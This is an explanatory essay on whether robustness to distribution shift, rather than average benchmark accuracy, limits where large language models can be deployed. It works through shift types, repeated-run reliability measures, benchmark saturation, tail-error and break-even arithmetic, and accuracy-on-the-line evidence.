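# Is robustness to distribution shift, rather than average accuracy, the binding constraint on deploying large language models?

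## What do distribution shift and binding constraint mean?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies use these models to answer customers, draft documents, write code and, as agents, carry out tasks with software tools. Developers usually test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and report its average-case accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right when each counts equally. The best models now score so high on many benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish them, but they still fail on some requests in actual use.

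Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or conditions in a model's training or testing and those in its actual use. Robustness is how little performance falls when inputs or conditions change. The binding constraint on deployment is the limit that, if relaxed, would let models do more of the work they are kept out of, when relaxing the other limits would not. Robustness is the binding constraint if weak robustness, more than low average accuracy, keeps models out of certain jobs.

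### The test distribution and the deployment distribution

A distribution lists the possible inputs and the probability of each. Let P be the test distribution, from which a benchmark's items come, and Q the deployment distribution, from which users' requests come. If a(x) is the probability that the model answers input x correctly, its expected accuracy is Σ P(x) a(x) on the test and Σ Q(x) a(x) in use, as long as the right answer to each input stays the same.

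The mix of questions alone can change a model's accuracy substantially. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Xingyu Zhao, 2026) cites scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, of 90.9 percent on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2 percent on another. A user who drew nine-tenths of their questions from the easier set would see about 87 percent accuracy, while someone with the opposite mix would see about 59 percent.

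Each input x also has a right answer y, so the full P and Q are distributions over pairs (x, y). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a shift as any difference between the training and test distributions of these pairs. The probability of a pair can be factored as P(x) P(y|x) or as P(y) P(x|y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

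In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer to any given input, P(y|x), does not. For example, developers may test a support assistant on "cancel my subscription", while customers may write "end my plan". Both wordings come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

In label shift, also called prior shift, the mix of right answers, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort messages into fraud reports and ordinary queries, and the model sorts 95 percent of each kind correctly. On a test set split evenly between the two, 95 percent of its fraud flags are right. In deployment, only one message in a hundred is a fraud report. Out of 10,000 messages, the model then flags 95 fraud reports and 495 ordinary queries, so only about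 one flag in six is right. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this drop because it is still 95 percent.

In concept shift, the distribution of correct answers for a given input, P(y|x), changes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model trained before 2023 which team Messi plays for. The model may favor Paris Saint-Germain, although the answer is now Inter Miami. Answers about laws, prices and software interfaces go out of date in the same way.

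The terminology for distribution shift is not settled. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" for a change in P(y|x), whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) uses it for cases where the underlying task stays the same and only incidental features change. These meanings are nearly opposite, so it is safer to identify a shift by which factor changes than by its name.

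The type matters because the remedies differ. A theorem by Ben-David and collaborators, which Zhilin Zhao sets out, covers sorting tasks with two classes:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ × (difference between old and new inputs) + λ*

Here λ* is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the kind in use could reach on the old and new data. Training on more varied wording can reduce the part of the error that comes from unfamiliar inputs. But if the right answers have changed, no single classifier fits both the old and new data, so λ* is large and the model needs the new facts.

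No model that learns only from old data can be robust to every conceivable shift. Suppose some inputs appear in the new data but never in the old. The old data could then be consistent with two opposite correct answers for those inputs. The model would behave the same way whichever answer was correct, so it would be wrong in at least one case. A claim of robustness is therefore meaningful only for a specified set of shifts.

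### Why "unlike the training data" is hard to check

Textbook definitions of distribution shift compare new inputs with the training data. This is easy for a small image classifier, because the researcher has the training set, but seldom easy for a large language model. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, lists three obstacles: the training data are proprietary, they are so broad that unfamiliar text is hard to find, and training has several phases, so it is unclear which phase's data should be the reference.

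Disclosure has not solved this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they reveal about their models, and the average was about 41 out of 100. Training data was among the topics they revealed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories such as publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets and synthetic data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). Nobody could use such a list to find out whether a particular phrasing or puzzle was in the training text.

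Some researchers avoid the problem by controlling the training themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories that should contain no typos, and put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words. Training a model from scratch on the clean stories exposes it to essentially no typos, so the altered text really is new to it, but the result is only a toy model. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) stayed closer to practice. It fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on one set of real user prompts and measured how far later prompts, or those from other users and places, differed from that set. However, this comparison leaves out the much larger body of text on which the original developers trained the models.

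Seegmiller and Preum also point out that earlier robustness studies mostly assumed a shift without measuring one. Most researchers alter a benchmark and record the fall in accuracy. That measures departure from P as the test distribution, which is observable, but not how the altered items relate to the training data. A model can look robust because the "new" items resemble text it was trained on, or fragile because it had memorized the original benchmark, which inflated its first score.

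### One request, three failures

Consider an assistant that handles subscriptions, and a customer who wants to cancel. The figures that follow are invented.

The customer writes "cancel my subscription". Developers tested exactly this message, and the assistant handles it correctly in 98 runs out of 100. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same message can lead to different actions, and this customer gets a bad run. The failure is due to chance, not to a change between test and use. The developers could have estimated its rate before release by running the message many times.

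Another customer writes "end my plan", and the assistant moves them to a cheaper plan. It handles this wording correctly only 70 percent of the time. One in ten cancellation requests in the test used this wording, but four in ten requests from real customers do. Because of this change, called covariate shift, accuracy on cancellations fell from 95.2 percent in the test to 86.8 percent in use. A single failure on "end my plan" involves chance, so it proves nothing about the wording. The evidence for shift is the difference in success rates between wordings over many runs, together with the change in how often customers use each wording.

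Concept shift occurs when the company then changes its refund policy, which reverses the right answer for one cancellation in ten, regardless of how the request is worded. The assistant keeps applying the old rule, and its accuracy falls to 78.1 percent.

If b(x) is the probability of a correct answer under the current policy, the whole fall splits into two sums:

Σ Q(x) b(x) − Σ P(x) a(x) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) a(x) + Σ Q(x) (b(x) − a(x))

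The changed mix of wordings accounts for 8.4 points and the changed policy for 8.7. Neither figure includes chance failures on unchanged requests. Those failures are part of the 4.8 percent error rate the assistant already had on the test, and they would remain even if Q matched P perfectly.

Whether a change counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the company includes its current policy in every prompt, a policy change gives the model an unfamiliar input, but the right answer to any given prompt stays the same. This turns concept shift into covariate shift, which is one reason companies supply such documents when the model is used.

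The chance failure is a failure of consistency, which means giving equally good results when the same input is run again. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs. They score robustness to wording as accuracy on rephrased requests divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The assistant's consistency is 0.92 on "cancel my subscription" and 0.16 on "end my plan", and its robustness to that rewording is 0.71.

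Reliability is the probability of doing the required job without failure under stated conditions of use. Xingyu Zhao takes this definition from software engineering. Under it, reliability depends on accuracy, robustness and consistency together. If ten independent cancellations arrive, the chance that the assistant handles all ten correctly is 61 percent under the test's mix of wordings and 24 percent under the real one. Rabanser and colleagues instead use "reliability" for a score that they keep separate from accuracy. This separation helps in diagnosis, but it gives an assistant that fails every time a perfect 1 for consistency of outcome, even though customers would consider that assistant unreliable.

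### Counting successes over repeated runs

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, because a company cannot make several attempts at helping each customer and keep the best.

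For a single task with success rate p and independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. If p is 90 percent, pass@3 is 99.9 percent and pass^3 is 72.9 percent.

Across many tasks, average accuracy no longer determines pass@3 or pass^3. Take two assistants that both average 80 percent on ten tasks. One always solves eight of them and never solves the other two, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 80 percent. The other solves every task 80 percent of the time, which gives a pass@3 of 99.2 percent and a pass^3 of 51.2 percent. The same average can therefore reflect either a missing ability or a lack of consistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction by sorting tasks into those that an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none.

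GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks in *τ-bench* lie between these extremes. It solved about 61 percent of the tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 2 percent, but it was about 25 percent, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had equal pass^3 and pass@3 on one group of tasks, which means it solved each of those tasks on all three attempts or on none.

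A gap between the two measures can have causes other than chance. In *τ-bench*, a second language model simulates the customer and rewords its messages on each run, so a low pass^k reflects both inconsistency and sensitivity to wording. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds that repeated runs are not independent when they share a prompt template or stored state, which makes the simple formulas misleading.

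### A test for the binding constraint

The term "binding constraint" comes from mathematical optimization, where a constraint binds if loosening it would improve the best achievable result. The binding constraint on a particular use of a language model is the property whose improvement alone would allow that use to go ahead.

Answering the question requires a standard that the use must meet. Xingyu Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which a billing assistant is accepted only if testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations end in a serious failure. The table applies the 2.5 percent limit to four invented uses and, for simplicity, treats the failure rates as known.

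| Use | Serious failures on familiar, unchanged requests | Further serious failures from shift | Other obstacle | Single improvement that would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing assistant | 1% | 3% | None | Robustness |
| Contract review | 4% | 1% | None | Fewer errors on familiar requests |
| Medical triage | 1% | 1% | No legal approval | Approval |
| Tax advice | 3% | 3% | None | None is enough alone |

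The billing assistant fits the robustness thesis because eliminating failures from shift would cut its failure rate from 4 percent to 1 percent, while perfecting its answers to familiar requests would only cut it to 3 percent. Contract review is the opposite case, and repeated runs would show whether its errors come from missing ability or from inconsistency. The triage system already meets the standard, so improving the model would not allow it to be deployed. The tax adviser has to improve in two ways at once, and neither limit is binding by itself.

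The same model could be used in all four cases, but its binding constraint would depend on which requests arrive, which failures count as serious, what limit someone has set and what permissions the use requires.

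## Why would rare inputs come to dominate failures?

Most of the billing assistant's failures came from shift. The case for robustness as the binding constraint predicts that more uses will come to look like that one as models improve. The argument has five premises:

1. The best models now make few errors on common kinds of request, so average scores saturate.
2. Real use also has a tail, made up of rare kinds of input that are individually unlikely but together form a small, steady share of requests.
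3. Error on the tail falls more slowly than error on common requests, so the tail causes a growing share of the remaining failures.
4. Tests mostly leave the tail out, so failures on it are failures under distribution shift.
5. Many valuable jobs, especially unsupervised ones, require a very low failure rate.

If all five hold, robustness decides whether models can do those jobs, and a higher average score on common requests adds little.

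### Who makes the argument

The idea of a dangerous tail of rare events comes largely from work on self-driving cars. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as anything under-represented in a system's training data, and argues that such events are too numerous to ignore even though each is unlikely. He compares them to lottery prizes. A million Powerball tickets would probably not include a $1 million prize, yet the biggest prizes matter most to the players. In the same way, severe crashes are rare per mile but matter most.

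Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, writes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that these networks generalize within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he calls outliers the "Achilles' Heel" of neural networks and equates this problem with what others call distribution shift.

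Other writers stress that unsupervised work demands high reliability. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. Karpathy said that each further nine takes the same amount of work. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about their study of agents, likewise expect the step from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as the step from 90 to 99. They think unreliability will remain a problem in high-stakes autonomous work until accuracy reaches between 99.9 and 99.999 percent.

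These last two accounts support the demand for a very low failure rate, but they don't show that rare inputs cause the remaining failures. Rabanser and colleagues name consistency and predictability as the biggest gaps. Their claim that each nine is equally hard is an expectation rather than a measurement, and they list it among the points they could be wrong about.

### Have average scores saturated?

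Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score that seems attainable. Their index compares the top score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

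A high index doesn't always mean that models make few errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, and the index was 0.92. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of several skills, had a higher index of 0.99 because its top models were indistinguishable, though they scored only about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, not mastery. Of the two benchmarks, only MATH-500 supports the argument about rare inputs, which requires low error on common requests.

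The figure of 29 also depends on a statistical choice, so "nearly half" is a rough estimate. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers treated a test of n items as if it had only √n. The 500 problems in MATH-500 therefore counted as about 22, which made the uncertainty much larger. With all 500, the same formula gives an index of about 0.14, which would count as low saturation. When the researchers recalculated the index with full test sizes, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little.

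The benchmarks that still separated the top models were mostly large, or hard and written by experts. Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level academic questions, had an index of 0.22, with 11.4 points between first and fifth place. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that earlier models did poorly on, also remained unsaturated despite years of exposure. Keeping test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison is weak. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated mainly because they were newer. The study's leaderboard examples feature models from 2025, and some of these tests may have saturated since.

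Error rates on familiar, well-defined tasks can be very low. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, cite earlier work in which leading models such as OpenAI's o1 failed about 0.1 percent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, after researchers had corrected errors in the benchmark's answers. They point out that models with high scores can still differ greatly in how often they fail, since a model with 99.9 percent accuracy fails 1,000 times in a million requests and one with 99.999 percent fails ten times. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, similarly argue that benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

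Premise 1 therefore holds for some kinds of task but not all. Where models still often fail at ordinary requests, rare inputs are not needed to explain the failures.

### How a small share of requests can cause most failures

Suppose the tail makes up a share w of requests, and call all other requests the core. Then:

total error = (1 − w) × core error + w × tail error

The tail's share of all failures is w × tail error, divided by total error.

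Suppose that w, the share of requests in the tail, is 2 percent, and that an early model gets 20 percent of core requests and 60 percent of tail requests wrong. Its total error is 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 60 = 20.8 percent. Tail errors account for 1.2 points of that, or about 6 percent of failures, so fixing all of them would only lower the total error to 19.6 percent.

A later model gets only 0.1 percent of core requests wrong but still fails on 30 percent of the tail. Its total error is 0.098 + 0.6 = 0.698 percent, so its average accuracy is about 99.3 percent. Tail requests now account for about 86 percent of failures. Fixing every core error would reduce total error only to 0.6 percent, while halving tail error would reduce it to about 0.4 percent.

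The result depends on how the two error rates change relative to each other, as a third model shows.

| Model | Core error | Tail error | Total error | Tail's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 60% | 20.8% | 6% |
| Later, with a stubborn tail | 0.1% | 30% | 0.70% | 86% |
| Later, with equal progress | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.10% | 6% |

The general condition comes from dividing the tail's failures by the core's:

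tail failures / core failures = [w / (1 − w)] × (tail error / core error)

With w fixed, the tail's share of failures rises only if the ratio of tail error to core error rises. So "more slowly" in premise 3 means a smaller proportional decline. In the example, tail error fell by 30 percentage points and core error by only 19.9, but core error fell 200-fold while tail error halved. When w is 2 percent, the tail causes most failures only if its error rate is more than 49 times the core's.

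The tail's share of failures also depends on its size. If the tail made up 0.2 percent of requests instead of 2 percent, it would account for about 38 percent of the later model's failures. Developers can estimate w only if they know what their users send, and they have to decide how rare a kind of input must be to count as part of the tail.

This calculation holds even without distribution shift. If 2 percent of a test's items also came from the tail, the model's test accuracy would be 99.3 percent, the same as in use. Shift occurs when the test under-represents those items. With no tail items in the test, measured accuracy would be 99.9 percent, and the model's error rate in use would be seven times what its developers expected. Marcus equates outliers with distribution shift, but an input can be rare in both testing and use, and a common input can be new to the model.

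### Why tail errors might persist

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, offers one explanation. Training adjusts a model slightly after each batch of text to make that text easier to predict. The expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often it appears, so common facts get steady reinforcement, and adjustments for other material can overwrite the rare ones. The survey cites a study in which models with publicly available weights missed about 60 percent of rare diseases, even though the prompt described the patient's relevant symptoms and signs.

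However, this evidence concerns what is rare in training text, which may not be rare in use. A clinic for rare diseases, for example, would regularly send a model questions about them. The survey also cites evidence that larger models lose less of this knowledge.

Another explanation is that testing can miss most rare problems. Koopman (2018) imagines a self-driving system that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so a billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 equally likely kinds, each turns up about ten times, and engineers may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, testing reveals only about 1 percent of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Both systems start with the same failure rate, but testing and repair greatly improve only the first. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling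 Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that having so many rare kinds of surprise could defeat development that relies on driving, failing and fixing.

The analogy with language models is imperfect because Koopman's engineers fix one kind of surprise at a time, whereas better general training can improve a language model on inputs that nobody has identified as a problem. Patel made a similar objection to Karpathy, saying that language models already have much of the general understanding that self-driving teams spent years building. Karpathy was not sure how much of it the models had without extra work, and said they still had many gaps.

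Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that the tail of failures need not be endless if a product does a limited job. They agree that no finite set of fixes can cover every possible use of a language model. But a contract-review tool with fixed document types, users and rules may keep failing in the same few ways, which its developers can list and fix. As evidence, they cite a study of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in which two types of error message accounted for 86 percent of failures across 14 models.

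That evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the two messages, AssertionError, usually means only that the program gave the wrong result, so it can cover many unrelated mistakes. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish such labels from underlying causes, and they assume, without having measured it, that a bounded product has a limited list of failures. Still, their argument suggests that premise 3 is more plausible for general-purpose assistants that accept almost any request than for narrow products whose inputs seldom change.

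None of this shows that tail error falls more slowly, and *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that robustness emerges once a model masters a task.

### When unattended use pays

Premise 5 is about cost. Suppose each success is worth V and each failure costs L. If the error rate is e, the average gain per task is (1 − e)V − eL. This is positive only when:

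e < V / (V + L)

If a success is worth $5 and a failure costs $5,000, the error rate must stay below 5/5,005, or about 0.1 percent, for the model to make a profit. Rabanser and colleagues give a range of 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy. The lower figure suits a job in which a failure costs about 1,000 times what a success is worth, and the upper figure suits one in which it costs about 100,000 times as much. In many jobs the ratio is much lower. If a failure costs no more than a success is worth, a model that is right slightly more than half the time makes a profit.

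Errors matter less when people review a model's output, because reviewers can catch mistakes before they do damage. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers check their output. They argue that an agent with a 90 percent success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works on its own.

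The break-even formula limits total error, so a failure on a common request counts as much toward the limit as an equally expensive failure on a rare one. The table applies the formula to the later model with the stubborn tail, assuming each success is worth $5. That model's total error is 0.698 percent. Removing all its core errors would reduce this to 0.6 percent, and removing all its tail errors would reduce it to 0.098 percent.

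| Cost of a failure | Error must stay below | What prevents unattended use |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.99% | Nothing |
| $5,000 | 0.0999% | Tail errors |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | Both core and tail errors |

Rare inputs cause 86 percent of failures in every row, but they are the binding constraint only in the middle row. When a failure costs $500, the model is already good enough to deploy. When a failure costs $50,000, the model would make too many mistakes on common inputs even if it never failed on rare ones.

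The source of the failures does matter if tail failures cost more than others. The average loss per task is then:

(1 − w) × core error × cost of a core failure + w × tail error × cost of a tail failure

Suppose a model is equally accurate on both kinds of request, but a tail failure does 100 times as much harm. If w is 2 percent, the tail causes only 2 percent of failures but 67 percent of the harm. Koopman makes this point about self-driving cars, where the severity of a rare event can matter more than its frequency. This doesn't apply to every rare request, since some are merely odd and getting them wrong does little harm.

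The formula compares using the model with leaving the job undone. If a person already does the job profitably, the model has to be more profitable than the person. For the $5 task with a $5,000 failure, suppose a worker charges $2 and makes one mistake in 10,000 tasks. If we ignore the model's running costs, its error rate would have to stay below about 0.05 percent, half the original limit, for it to be the better choice.

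Averages also assume that the company can absorb its losses. A single failure that bankrupts it is not offset by thousands of small gains.

### A yardstick for comparing shifts

Robustness to one kind of shift may matter far more than robustness to another. A useful comparison needs four quantities:

- how often the shift occurs
- how much accuracy it costs when it does
- how costly the resulting errors are
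- how hard those errors are to notice

Multiplying the first two gives the number of extra errors per request. Multiplying that by the average severity of an error gives the expected loss. This follows the standard definition of risk as probability times severity, which Rabanser and colleagues use to score agents' safety. Errors that are harder to notice tend to be more severe, because people can often limit the harm if they catch an error early.

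The following figures, which are hypothetical, compare two shifts over 10,000 requests to a customer-service assistant.

| | Customers use new wording | Company changes a refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests affected | 4,000 | 100 |
| Accuracy lost on those requests | 2 points | 60 points |
| Extra errors | 80 | 60 |
| Share of errors noticed in time | 90% | 10% |
| Cost if noticed | $1 | $1 |
| Cost if missed | $50 | $200 |
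| Expected loss | $472 | $10,806 |

The new wording affects 40 times as many requests and causes more errors, but the rule change costs about 23 times as much. Wording errors are easy to spot here because the assistant does something the customer didn't ask for. When it applies the old refund rule, its answer looks normal, and the customer and the company may both fail to notice the mistake. A benchmark that reported only lost accuracy would show that the rule change is harder for the model, but not how often it matters or what it costs.

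Whether errors get noticed depends partly on the model. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then checked whether successes received higher ratings than failures. Newer models generally did better at this on simulated customer service, but not noticeably better on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research and file-handling tasks. Koopman describes the same difficulty in robotaxis, which can call a remote human for help but first have to detect that they need it. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for.

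A single expected loss can also hide rare, catastrophic errors. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time could cause catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent, and they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. For the same reason, a company comparing shifts needs a separate limit on errors it could not recover from, however small their expected loss.

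## Does robustness rise with average accuracy?

Models with higher average accuracy may usually do better on unfamiliar inputs too. If so, robustness needs little separate work. This view is a strong rival to the idea that errors on rare inputs fall more slowly than errors on common ones. The best evidence for it comes from image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories.

### Accuracy on the line

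Researchers built many test sets for distribution shift before language models became widespread. Yu and colleagues list several, including DomainNet, which varies the style of images, Waterbirds, which changes their backgrounds, and ImageNet-C, which corrupts them. WILDS collected shifts from real applications, including photographs from wildlife cameras and tissue slides from hospitals not seen in training.

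In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used several datasets to test how well accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data. They tested more than 3,000 models on new images from the same source as their training data and on images from a different source, then plotted one score against the other.

Before plotting, they applied a probit transform to both scores. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve's area to its left. The probits of 50, 90, 99 and 99.9 percent are 0, 1.28, 2.33 and 3.09, so the transform stretches out differences near 100 percent. On this scale, the models lay close to a straight line:

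probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ slope × probit(original accuracy) + intercept

One comparison took 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested them on a newer set assembled in much the same way. The line relating accuracy on the original test images to accuracy on the newer ones accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in the newer scores. The figure was 98.4 percent for 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Models did worse on the shifted images, but by a predictable amount. Older methods such as nearest neighbors fell on the same line as modern neural networks, and changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

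Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical explanation of why this might happen. Suppose two categories form two clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction and changes their separation and spread. A classifier trained without any information about that direction will almost certainly be nearly insensitive to the movement. The changes in separation and spread still affect it, but they affect every such classifier in the same way. The explanation fails if someone picks the direction to exploit the model's weaknesses, or if earlier training provided information about it.

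### Where the line breaks

Some shifts produced no such line. Camelyon17, part of WILDS, tests whether models can detect tumors in tissue slides from hospitals that stain and scan them differently. Models that scored 95 percent on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on slides from a new one. A hospital choosing among those models would learn almost nothing from their accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals.

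Random noise on CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, and the line accounted for only 44 percent of the variation. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same statistical pattern as the images, the figure rose to 93 percent. Even for artificial corruptions, how well original accuracy predicts accuracy under shift depends on the details of the shift.

Wrong labels in the training data can make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on the original data rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted many of the labels. Among networks that had memorized every wrong label, those with higher original accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. The correlation stayed positive when the labels were clean, and was weaker but still positive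 when the networks had not fully memorized the noise. In a separate simulation with noisy labels, more data raised original accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. Language models seldom memorize all of their web text during pretraining, so this reversal is probably more likely during repeated fine-tuning on a small, badly labeled dataset.

### Effective robustness

Because shifted accuracy usually rises with original accuracy, a high score on shifted data doesn't prove that a model is unusually robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's original accuracy predicts:

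effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(original accuracy)

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus β, the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same original accuracy achieve. In their example, one model falls from 80 to 75 percent and another from 90 to 76 percent. The second is slightly more accurate on shifted data but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5. If ordinary models fell from 80 to 68 percent and from 90 to 79 percent (invented figures), the first model's effective robustness would be +7 points (75 − 68) and the second's −3 (76 − 79).

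Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not help with naturally occurring shifts. Only larger and more varied training data helped with several of these shifts, and it did not help reliably. One network trained on a wider range of image categories gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on 300 million images lost 0.23 points.

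A model can also have high effective robustness and still perform poorly. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images gained 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of similar video frames. But where Taori and colleagues could compare these networks with the same kind of network without that training, the specially trained ones scored 8.5 points lower on those frames. A company choosing a model for shifted inputs would want the one with higher accuracy on those inputs, whether or not it had higher effective robustness.

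### The gap shrinks while the ratio grows

This example uses an illustrative probit line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.7, which doesn't come from data on any language model. An original accuracy of 90 percent has a probit of 1.28. Subtracting 0.7 leaves 0.58, which corresponds to a shifted accuracy of about 72 percent. The last column of the table assumes that 10 percent of requests are shifted.

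| Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap in points | Shifted error ÷ original error | Share of failures from shifted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.0% | 18.0 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.4 | 48% |

Both sides can therefore be right. From the first row to the last, errors on shifted requests fall 33-fold without any work aimed at robustness, and the gap in error rates almost disappears. But errors on original requests fall 100-fold, so shifted requests cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

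Shifted requests can cause a growing share of failures without causing most of them. If 2 percent of requests were shifted, they would cause about 15 percent of failures in the last row. To cause most failures, their error rate would again have to be 49 times that of other requests, which happens on this line only when the original error rate is about five in a billion. The tail in the earlier example, with its persistent 30 percent error rate, lies far below this line. Anyone who expects a tail like that has to explain why higher accuracy on common requests would reduce its errors so little.

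The conclusion also depends on the slope. With the same intercept and a slope of 0.8, the ratio of error rates would rise from 3.7 to 38 over the same range. With a slope of 1.2, it would fall from 2.0 to 1.3, and shifted requests would cause a shrinking share of failures.

### Evidence from language models

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to the image studies. It compared loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, across datasets for more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved stages of a model's training. Loss on one dataset predicted loss on another along a smooth curve. Changing the model's size or replacing the usual transformer design with a very different one called Mamba barely moved the curve. Changing the pretraining data moved it substantially, which fits what Taori and colleagues found for images. *Disentangling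 Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that loss on familiar text predicts loss on unfamiliar text better than geometric features of the network do.

These results don't establish the same relation for accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no matched pairs of original and shifted tests, so they compared general text with various tasks. Low loss also doesn't guarantee correct answers. One Mamba model's loss followed the curve on a set of science questions, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

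In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets that require similar judgments. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 96.1 percent on it and the largest OLMo2 model scored 98.0 percent. On a shifted set of science sentences, OPT scored 76.8 percent and OLMo2 60.7 percent. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs, OLMo2 scored 69.6 percent and OPT 49.7 percent, roughly the 50 percent expected from guessing. A single robustness score would have hidden this reversal. When the researchers controlled for accuracy on the original dataset, success on one shifted dataset did not consistently predict success on another.

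The strongest current case that robustness rises with accuracy comes from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. They gave nine open-weight models 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. They tested each item under 24 settings that varied the wording, the number of worked examples, stray characters and the randomness of the model's output. An item counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times. Average accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variation in robustness. They conclude that, as models advance, robustness "may increasingly cease to be a primary bottleneck".

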